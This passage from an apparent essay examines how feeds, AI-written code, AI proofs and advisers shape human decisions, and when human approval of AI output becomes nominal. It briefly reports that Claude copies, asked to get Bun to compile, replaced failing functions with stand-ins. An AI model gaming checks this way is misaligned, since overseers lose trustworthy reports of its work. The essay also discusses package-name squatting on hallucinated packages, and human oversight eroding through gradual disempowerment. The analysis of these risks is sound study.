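Some of the difference probably comes from what the researchers changed. A chronological feed removes some harmful content and adds other harmful content, as the Facebook figures show, and the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post they expected to make people hostile, which made up about 11% of what their participants saw before the intervention. Facebook feeds may also contain less political material to rearrange. According to Iyer, links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook, though this figure leaves out political posts without links.

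The X experiment suggests that the history of the feed matters as well. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more accounts run by conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues also compared participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one, although this analysis used a much smaller sample. People still follow the same accounts after the ranking is turned off. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced whom people followed, an experiment that turned it off in 2020 would have missed that influence.

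This explanation is plausible, but the two groups on X had chosen their original settings themselves. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

The experiments also measured different things. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than political identities. That would explain why the X ranking changed views on Ukraine but not party loyalty, though it doesn't explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in feelings towards the other party after one week. They may have found one because their intervention was more targeted, or because they asked so soon afterwards. Their estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effect could be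 close to zero.

None of these experiments can measure what ranking does to a whole society. When researchers give one person a chronological feed, her friends still see ranked feeds and share what they find there. Newspapers and politicians also still write what the ranking favors. Ranking could therefore have a large effect on what everybody writes even if the experiments find no effect on individuals.

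### Whether the feed was an agent all along

The field experiments support the claim that a system can change people by ordering information, but they don't show that such a system must be an agent. The extension that Piccardi and colleagues built followed a fixed rule, and it would have moved the same posts down the feed even if doing so had made people colder towards the other party. By the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, the extension was not an agent, although the researchers who chose the rule for its expected effect were agents. A chronological feed, which only sorts posts by time, is an even clearer case of a system that is not an agent, yet it increased Facebook users' exposure to untrustworthy sources.

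A feed that sorts posts by predicted clicks scores each post by how the user is likely to react, whereas Google Maps scores a route by how long the drive would take. If people began clicking on posts about cooking instead of gossip, the company would retrain the model and the feed would put cooking first. The model that predicts clicks needn't be an agent, but the system that combines it with sorting and retraining does choose its outputs for their effect on people, even if that effect is only a click.

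The change in views on Ukraine may have been a by-product of selecting popular posts, so it doesn't show that the feed chooses posts for their effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which suggests that the ranking favours popular posts. The ranked feed also showed 20% more conservative posts, but only 3% more liberal ones. Earlier research, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that the ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so a deliberate choice by Musk is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, though the experiment can't rule one out.

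Carroll and colleagues' long-term ranking system moves simulated users towards certain tastes because users with those tastes engage more later. If the researchers made different tastes bring more engagement and retrained the system, it would presumably push users towards those tastes instead. The system, together with its training, is an agent with respect to people's tastes, although it only ranks items.

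Feeds therefore provide examples for both sides of the dispute, depending on which effect one considers. The distinction also affects which remedies are likely to work. If a feed changes opinions only as a by-product, its operator can find the posts responsible and move them down, as Piccardi and colleagues did. But blocking one way of producing the change may only lead the system to another when training rewards the change itself, as happened with the booking chatbot.

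## Outputs that work without being understood

Feeds, forecasts and persuasive chatbots affect the world by changing what people believe, want or notice. Other outputs, called executable artifacts, work when somebody runs, builds or synthesises them, whether or not that person understands them. For example, an accountant can copy a short program from a chatbot into a spreadsheet and use it to sort 10,000 invoices, even though she can't read the code. Circuit designs and DNA sequences are also executable artifacts.

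Advice has no effect on somebody who ignores it. If a chatbot tells an accountant that an invoice is fraudulent and she doesn't believe it, she will pay the invoice. But if the chatbot writes her a program that deletes every invoice above £10,000, her beliefs affect only whether she runs it. Once she does, the program deletes those invoices even if she thinks it only sorts them.

Different flood warnings matter because they lead a town's residents to do different things. An artifact's user may do the same thing every time, which is to press "run", and the artifact's content then determines what happens. Her choice of whether to run it carries one bit of information, while a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters, each A, C, G or T, holds 2,000 bits. She makes a real decision, but it determines very little of what she brings about.

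### When reading cannot reveal the effect

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky imagines an oracle that outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A cell would use the sequence to build a chain of smaller molecules, which would fold into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Yudkowsky points out that people couldn't even verify for themselves that the chain would fold as predicted. AI programs have since become good at predicting such shapes, but a biologist who used one to check the oracle's prediction would be comparing one machine's output with another's.

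Suppose that a technician orders the sequence from a supplier. If the oracle had printed a useless or poisonous sequence, she would have seen another page of the same four letters and ordered it just as readily. She can refuse to order a sequence, but she has no basis for deciding when to refuse. Karnofsky could still say that she is the one who acts. But he expected a human step to bring benefits because the user could compare the options, and she can't, so she only passes on the oracle's effect.

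Other artifacts are easy to check even for someone who couldn't have made them. Yudkowsky mentions that researchers took some 30 years to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Anybody can carry out the moves and see whether they work, and a failure wastes only a minute. Scientists could test the protein too, in cells, then animals, then patients, but this would take years and could hurt people if the oracle was wrong.

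### More code than people can review

Software companies keep detailed records of how people check artifacts. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before somebody merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

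By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. This comparison covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. According to the company's own labels, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests by then. The tools probably explain only part of the increase, since the main estimate of their effect on a developer's output is a factor of 1.46. Review changed as well:

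| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. This is evidence that most of the extra work reached the product. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of review, because the rate depends on both the code and the reviewers. Suppose nine of 100 changes are faulty and reviewers reject those nine. A year later, 20 of 100 are faulty, and reviewers reject nine of them and miss 11. The merge rate is 91% in both years.

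What happens after a merge is more informative. Developers often undo a change that causes trouble with another pull request, called a revert, and the share of reverts fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage. Reverts only reflect faults that somebody noticed, so a change that exposes customers' passwords might stay in place for years.

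The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, so reviewers don't seem to have become lazy. But the median reviewer also silently approved about twice as many as before, as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If the shares in the table apply to the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but we can't tell from these records.

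Other data suggest that the company is not unusual, although the pattern is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor. But for the developers it calls "fleet operators", whose work shows the most automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

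Many of these coding tools can edit files and run commands, so they are not information-only systems. Reviewers would face the same problem if a chatbot printed the code and a developer pasted it in, because they would have just as much code to read.

### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner set out to move Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors before a program runs. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, far more than he could read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

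The finished change added just over a million lines. To read each line once, Sumner would have had to read 127 lines a minute, 12 hours a day, for 11 days. One copy of Claude wrote each piece, and at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Sumner compared many passages with the original himself and checked whether the reviewing copies caught discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions and let the copies redo the work. Once, when he asked them to get the code to compile (pass the checks that come before a program can run), they replaced functions that caused errors with stand-ins.

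Sumner relied most on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The tests are written in a different language from either the old or the new version, so they could be run on both. He merged the change once every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

The new version still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the program worked for the developers, whose version kept the check, but failed for some users. Another lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some projects exceeded.

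Tests miss such faults because they can only sample the inputs a program might receive. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the account of the project is his own, but there is some outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, found the names of 563 Rust files in it and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Anthropic also says that individual developers there moved ten code packages to new languages within a month, and presents Bun as one example. But translation is a favourable case, because the Bun team understood the original, could compare the two versions line by line, and had tests that predated the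 translation. Someone who asks for an entirely new program has none of these advantages.

### Packages that do not exist

Running a program to see whether it works can itself cause harm. Programmers often download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public collections. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and usually the download fails. But *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper about preventing this problem, warns that attackers can register the names that models often invent. The download then succeeds, so the recommendation looks correct to the programmer even though she has installed whatever the attacker put there.

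Spracklen and colleagues studied these invented packages in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). PackMonitor reports that they collected over a million recommendations from 16 models, using about 40,000 programming questions. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), they found that invented packages are common and that the rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

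*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) later tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models could look up information first. Some of the models were very small, and one of these invented nearly half the packages it named, so the average is a poor guide to the leading models.

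A computer can check each package name in the code against the list of registered packages, even if the programmer doesn't understand the code. This catches names that nobody has registered, but it misses any name an attacker has already registered. To catch those, the programmer would have to find out who published the package and what it contains, or run it first on a machine where it can't damage anything.

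### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes check an argument without following it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, on 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. For the others, a mathematician has to read the argument and judge every step.

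To use Lean, an author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language. A fairly small core program then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. The person who runs the check doesn't have to know what the proof is about. An author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", which lets the rest of the proof go through, but anybody can search for the word. Quartz (2026) reports that it doesn't appear in ten proofs that OpenAI released in August.

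Errors soon turned up in the unchecked manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One argument had a wrong plus or minus sign, which affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow, however plausible it looks to a referee. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

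A Lean proof certifies only the formal statement, so someone has to check that it is the statement people care about. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses Lean to test AI systems on open problems, is confident in a checked solution only if the formal statement is correct. Suppose an author wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines a prime as a number divisible by 1 and by itself, forgetting to add "and by nothing else". Every positive whole number then counts as prime, so the statement becomes trivial to prove (100 = 50 + 50, for example), and Lean accepts the proof.

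The formal proof may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Anybody who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

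Lean also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, or explain it. According to Infobae, the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He could accept the theorem if a valid formal proof accompanied it, but he would have trouble using its ideas to prove anything else.

### Instructions that need skilled hands

A recipe falls between advice and an executable artifact. A bread machine can carry one out without a baker, but a person following the same recipe on paper has to be able to tell when the dough has risen enough. Laboratory protocols often require this kind of skill too, and written tests of AI models don't measure how much of that skill a reader lacks.

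*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting biological work, and examines whether this helps beginners in a real laboratory. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those who could use language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent assessors judged the results.

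Good instructions were evidently not enough for most of these beginners. The trial is weaker evidence that the models made no difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed even a halving or doubling of the chance of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer models are better. A model that is better at spotting a beginner's mistake from a description or a photograph might supply some of the missing skill.

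When instructions take skill to carry out, the people following them have a chance to notice that something is wrong. An experienced chemist, for example, may recognise a dangerous step halfway through. Having a machine carry out the same instructions removes that chance unless somebody has programmed it to stop.

### From reading to trust

The person who decides whether to use an artifact can check it in ways that demand less and less understanding of how it works.

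Reading the program demands the most of the accountant and leaves her the veto Karnofsky had in mind. She could learn enough to read a ten-line program and refuse to run it because one line deletes invoices, but few people could do this for a million lines.

If she tests the program instead, she needs to know what it should do but not how it does it. She might run it on a copy of her files and count the invoices afterwards. She then has to judge which tests to use and where to run them safely. If the developers trained the system to pass tests, its remaining errors will tend to be in things the tests don't cover, as with the stand-ins that allowed Bun to compile.

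Formal checking can cover every possible input. A proof that the program never deletes a file holds even if the system that wrote it was trained to deceive her, because a valid proof doesn't depend on its source. She still has to choose the right statement to prove, since a program that never deletes a file could still change the amounts on the invoices.

If she can't do any of this, she has to trust someone. In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. According to Hindustan Times, it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Other mathematicians could only ask how reliable OpenAI and the committee were. A user who runs a program on trust is in the same position. The program may be an executable artifact, but the claim that it is safe to run is advice, and her decision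 depends on whether she believes that claim.

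## Advisers who hold power over those who formally decide

Ministers, monarchs and company directors have often had to act on claims they couldn't check, and some of the people who supplied those claims ended up deciding what happened. Political theorists described how advisers can gain this power long before economists modeled it.

### Knowledge and access

The German sociologist Max Weber attributed the power of officials to their knowledge. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he compared a political ruler dealing with trained officials to an amateur facing experts. A finance minister may serve for three years, while the officials below her have drafted budgets for thirty and keep the files. Weber thought that officials protect this advantage through secrecy, because a ruler who knows little about their work is less able to criticise it. He thought even an absolute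 monarch could do little against them. He proposed a parliament with the power to question officials and demand their documents.

Carl Schmitt, a jurist who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in a 1954 dialogue on power that every ruler depends on reports and advice, so people compete for access to the ruler, and whoever controls that access shares the ruler's power. A doorkeeper who knows nothing about taxes or war can have this kind of influence by deciding whose papers reach the ruler.

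US President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke on 2 October 1919, and for months very few people outside his household and his doctors saw him. His wife Edith acted as his doorkeeper. She read the papers that arrived, chose which to bring to him and carried back his answers. In her memoir she insisted that she never made a decision about public affairs, and that she decided only what was important enough for him to see, and when.

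Historians disagree about how much power Edith Wilson had. She wrote that while the Senate was considering the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson had negotiated, she begged him to accept the changes that senators wanted. He refused, and the treaty failed. If her account is accurate, he still decided that question himself. But she strongly influenced whom he heard from before he refused, and nobody can know whether he would have decided differently after a few long conversations with his opponents.

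### When the person in charge is too busy to check

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned Weber's idea into a mathematical model. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In the model, a boss and a subordinate, for example a minister and an official, face several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Some would be disastrous, so a minister who knows nothing won't pick one blindly. She learns what all the projects would do with probability E, and the official learns it with probability e. There are then three cases:

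- If the minister is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the official proposes.
- If only the official is informed, he proposes his own favourite. She approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing and she can't identify a better one.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The official therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e, although the minister has the right to overrule him every time.

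Both of them also choose how hard to study. Suppose that the minister's favourite project is worth 1 to her, and that the official's favourite is worth 1 to him but on average only ½ to her. Studying costs him e²/2 and costs her kE²/2, where k is higher the busier she is. Each of them works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains, which gives

e = 1 − E and kE = 1 − ½e.

He works less if she is likely to be informed, because his work is then wasted. She works less if he is likely to bring her something acceptable. Solving the two equations shows what happens when the minister's attention becomes twice as expensive:

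| | Less busy (k = 1.5) | Busier (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Minister is informed | 50% | 20% |
| Official is informed | 50% | 80% |
| Official's proposal goes through | 25% | 64% |
| Nothing happens | 25% | 16% |
| Average value of the result to the minister | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| The same, minus the cost of her own effort | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The official now decides most of the time, though no rule has changed. The projects suit the minister less well, but she is slightly better off overall because he does more of the work. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run organisation may deliberately overload its managers, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere.

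Urgency has a similar effect. If a project loses value with every week of delay, the minister will investigate only briefly and is more likely to approve it without understanding it. But her approval is never automatic if some of the official's proposals could harm her. She can then refuse to approve any project until he shows her evidence that it won't harm her. Even an ignorant minister therefore keeps some control if she can verify the evidence.

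The model also shows when an official gains from the secrecy Weber described. Suppose the official has notes that would make the minister's study easier. If he shares them, she is more likely to choose her own favourite, and he loses the chance e of getting his. He therefore shares them only if her favourite is worth more than e to him. That threshold is 0.5 with the less busy minister and 0.8 with the busier one. The busier minister needs the notes more but is less likely to get them. *Advice and Competence* (2025) finds related tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect.

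One could try to measure an official's real authority by counting how often the minister overrules him. But Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be rejected, so a low count may mean either that the official controls the minister or that he anticipates her wishes. They suggest also checking whom the decisions benefit and whom outsiders try to win over. For example, in the winter of 1919, cabinet members who wanted something from President Wilson wrote to his wife.

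### An adviser whose bias the listener knows

A minister who can't check a claim can still allow for the interests of the person making it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending them and nobody can verify them. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture solves a simple version of the model.

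Suppose the right defence budget, by the minister's standards, is equally likely to be anything from zero to £100 million, and only a general knows the figure. He always wants £10 million more than that, and she knows this. No exact figure he gives her is credible, because if she believed his figures, he would add £10 million to each, and if she subtracted £10 million from whatever he said, he would add £20 million.

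The general can still credibly tell her whether the right budget is low or high. Let t be the boundary between the two, in millions. After hearing "low", she budgets the middle of the lower range, t/2. After hearing "high", she budgets the middle of the upper range, (t + 100)/2. If the right figure is exactly t, the general wants t + 10, and he has to be indifferent between the two budgets. So t + 10 must lie halfway between them:

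t + 10 = ½ × [t/2 + (t + 100)/2], which gives t = 30.

"Low" then leads to a budget of £15 million and "high" to one of £65 million. If the right figure is £29 million, the general wants £39 million, which is closer to £15 million than to £65 million, so he truthfully says "low". He can't credibly use a third message such as "medium", because each range has to be £40 million wider than the one below it, and three such ranges wouldn't fit between 0 and £100 million. If his bias were £25 million or more, he couldn't credibly tell her anything.

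The general's bias doesn't raise spending on average, but it makes the budget less precise, which is worse for both him and the minister. The budget is £15 million 30% of the time and £65 million 70% of the time, which averages £50 million, the same as the average of the right figures. The minister still learns something useful from him, since her average squared error is 63% smaller than if she ignored him.

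She is protected only because she knows how biased he is and allows for it. If she trusted him, every budget would be £10 million too high, up to the £100 million limit. Real listeners may be more trusting than the model assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which listeners relied on messages more than the theory predicts. But advisers also revealed more than it predicts, and both sides earned about as much as predicted.

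### Choosing which evidence to produce

An adviser who can't lie may have more power than one who can. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

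If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits all of 100 defendants and is right about 70. If he orders tests that reveal everything, she convicts the 30 guilty ones and is right every time. But he does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. It points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The probability that such a defendant is guilty is

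0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%,

which is just enough, so the judge convicts 60 people. She knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she can't do better with the evidence she has. She is right about 70 of the 100 defendants, exactly as often as if she had seen no evidence. The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions that a full investigation would produce, and 30 innocent people go to prison.

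Counting how often the judge rejects the evidence wouldn't reveal the prosecutor's influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever an adviser can achieve by choosing what to investigate, he can also achieve by making recommendations that a rational listener always follows. The judge would follow an honest prosecutor's recommendations just as reliably.

Her standard of proof limits what the prosecutor can do. If she could commit to convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely, his best investigation would mislead her about roughly three innocent defendants instead of 30. She would convict about 33 people and be right about 97 of the 100. But she would have to acquit someone who is 60% likely to be guilty, even though a conviction would more likely be right.

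The prosecutor's power also depends on knowing how common guilt is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know this. The prosecutor also has to choose the tests before he sees their results. If he could hide unwelcome results, a judge who knew this would give less weight to the ones he showed her. In *bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion, an economist relates the model to persuasive AI. The discussion also includes doubts that anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most real cases.

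### Writing the options

Some advisers have power even when they know no more than the decision-maker. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much the outcome can depend on who writes the proposal. Suppose a town votes on its school budget and the typical voter wants £5 million. Only the school board may propose a figure, and if voters reject it, the budget falls to £2 million. The typical voter prefers any figure between £2 million and £8 million to that fallback, because it is closer to what she wants. A board that wants the largest possible budget can therefore propose £7.9 million and win.

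The board's power comes from the bad fallback and the lack of other proposals. With a fallback of £4 million, the board couldn't get more than £6 million. If a parents' group could put £5 million on the same ballot, that figure would win.

An official does the same thing as the board when he offers a minister three options, two of which she could never defend in public. A doorkeeper does it in a more extreme form. When Edith Wilson didn't bring her husband a paper, usually nothing happened on the matter, and he didn't know he had missed a choice.

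### Rivals, audits and dismissal

Advice becomes control when the person in charge can't easily check it, has nobody else to ask, and would suffer from refusing it. Rival advisers, audits, and the threat of dismissal each weaken some of these conditions.

A rival adviser helps if he has a reason to find what the first adviser left out. A defence lawyer who can order a test that clears innocent clients would save the 30 people the judge wrongly convicted. President Franklin Roosevelt was known for giving the same task to several aides without telling them about each other, so he could compare their reports. Rivals can help only if they can reach the person in charge, which is why Schmitt thought access mattered so much.

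Audits often happen after an adviser has acted. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who lets a subordinate start projects without permission but can stop them later at a cost. If the boss is a minister and stopping a project costs her £2 million, she will stop one that would lose her £5 million but not one that would lose her £1 million. An official who understands this can start projects that each lose her almost £2 million. Over a hundred projects she could lose nearly £200 million, although she would have stopped a single project that would lose that much.

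Dismissal has the same kind of drawback, because the minister has to find and train somebody else. This becomes harder as she comes to depend on the official, much as reliance grows with use in Oberman's model of an adviser. She also needs a reason to dismiss him, which she may get only from other people. In February 1920, President Wilson forced out his Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, who had been calling cabinet meetings while Wilson was ill. Wilson could still dismiss officials, but he used that power against someone who could have given him information he lacked.

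### Where the comparison with AI fails

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems could gain this kind of power across a whole society. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and thinking. A king, for example, had to keep his tax collectors fed if he wanted taxes. If AI systems collected the taxes and did most other work, rulers and firms would lose this reason to look after people, even if no AI system was seeking power.

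Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. Companies that supervise AI systems closely may lose to companies that let the systems decide, and the systems' work may be too fast and complex for people to follow. People may also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. In Aghion and Tirole's model, all of this would make it harder for the minister to inform herself. If k rose from 3 to 20 in the example, she would be informed less than 3% of the time and her adviser's proposals would go through 95% of the time.

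This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet measured a society losing control in this way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while the systems still needed people to correct their mistakes, states and firms would continue to depend on people.

The models of human advisers also assume that the adviser wants something. A predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose would have no favourite project. A minister who approved all its recommendations without reading them would lose control without anybody else gaining it.

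Rivalry and dismissal may also work differently for AI advisers. A minister who replaces a general gets a different person, but one who changes software supplier may get the same model under another name. Two assistants built on the same model wouldn't be real rivals.

In one respect, the minister could be better protected against an AI adviser than against a general. The general's influence was limited because she knew his bias, and she could have learned it only from his past conduct. An auditor can measure an AI model's bias by running tests on a copy of the model, like the one for equally good suppliers. She could then correct for the bias, at least on the kinds of question the auditor tested and until the developer updates the model.

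## Whether human approval is still a decision

Approval is nominal when a person would have given it whether or not the recommendation was right. A minister who corrects an adviser's figures for a known bias is still making the decision, but a minister who signs whatever reaches her desk is not. A single signature can't show whether approval was nominal, because that depends on what the person would have done with a different recommendation. For example, a pharmacist who approves a correct dose may have checked it carefully or may not have been paying attention.

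Karnofsky's case for tools relies on a person who can refuse. In Oberman's model, a person who approves everything has an influence coefficient of 1, the maximum.

### Why the override rate proves little by itself

The override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects, is the easiest thing to count. Reviewers ought to accept good recommendations, so a low rate can look suspicious even when they are doing their job well. If the software is wrong once in a thousand cases, a perfect reviewer will override it only that often.

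In symbols,

override rate = (1 − e) × r + e × w,

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer overrides a right one and w is the chance that she overrides a wrong one. A good reviewer has a low r and a high w. If her approval is nominal, r and w are equal, because she treats right and wrong recommendations alike. When e is 2%, r counts for 49 times as much as w, so the override rate depends almost entirely on how she treats the recommendations that were right.

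Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben each review 1,000 benefit claims, and that the software has got 20 of each thousand wrong.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 1 of 980 | 20 of 980 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 40 |

Without review, 20 decisions would have been wrong. Anna prevents nearly all of these errors. Ben doubles their number, which is about the same result as if he had chosen 20 claims at random.

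The override rate is more informative alongside an independent measure of the error rate, because each override corrects at most one error. If an independent check finds that 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 2%, they are approving at least four in five of the wrong recommendations.

### Better signs of a real decision

An organisation can measure w by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong with the real ones, recording whether the reviewer approves them, and cancelling them before they take effect. A reviewer who usually catches three errors in ten would miss ten in a row only about 3% of the time, so even ten planted errors can identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones. They also have to be rare, because reviewers will be more alert than usual if every fifth case is a planted error.

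Time per case is easier to collect. Somebody who approves an 800-word file after five seconds hasn't read it. But the average can mislead, since an average of one minute could come from a minute on every case, or from five seconds on 95 cases and 18 minutes on each of the other five. The second pattern may be sensible if the reviewer has a good way of choosing the five. A long time doesn't prove careful review either, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

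Reviewers also need evidence other than the recommendation. If a clerk sees only a score of 17 out of 20, she can't tell whether it is correct, no matter how long she looks at it.

Finally, the reviewer has to be free to disagree. An auditor can compare what she has to do to approve a recommendation with what she has to do to refuse it. If approving takes one click, and refusing takes a written explanation and a conversation with her manager, she may approve recommendations that she believes are wrong. An auditor who plants errors can see that she approved them, but not why, so the auditor would also have to ask her, preferably anonymously.

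### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. Errors of omission occur when a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission occur when a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Pilots who stop scanning their instruments because no alarm has sounded risk an error of omission.

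In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists for errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, considers their experiment the clearest estimate available. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

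| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers did about as well as people would if they accepted four suggestions in five regardless of whether they were right. Some of the mistakes may have been the readers' own, since a wrong rating didn't have to match the software's wrong suggestion. Even so, a hospital that relied on these readers to catch the software's errors would have had little protection. The very experienced readers did better but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

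The experiment differed from a working hospital in ways that could have skewed the result in either direction. No patient would suffer from a mistake, which may have made the readers less careful. But a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose radiologists' trust within weeks. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the readers would have done with no suggestion.

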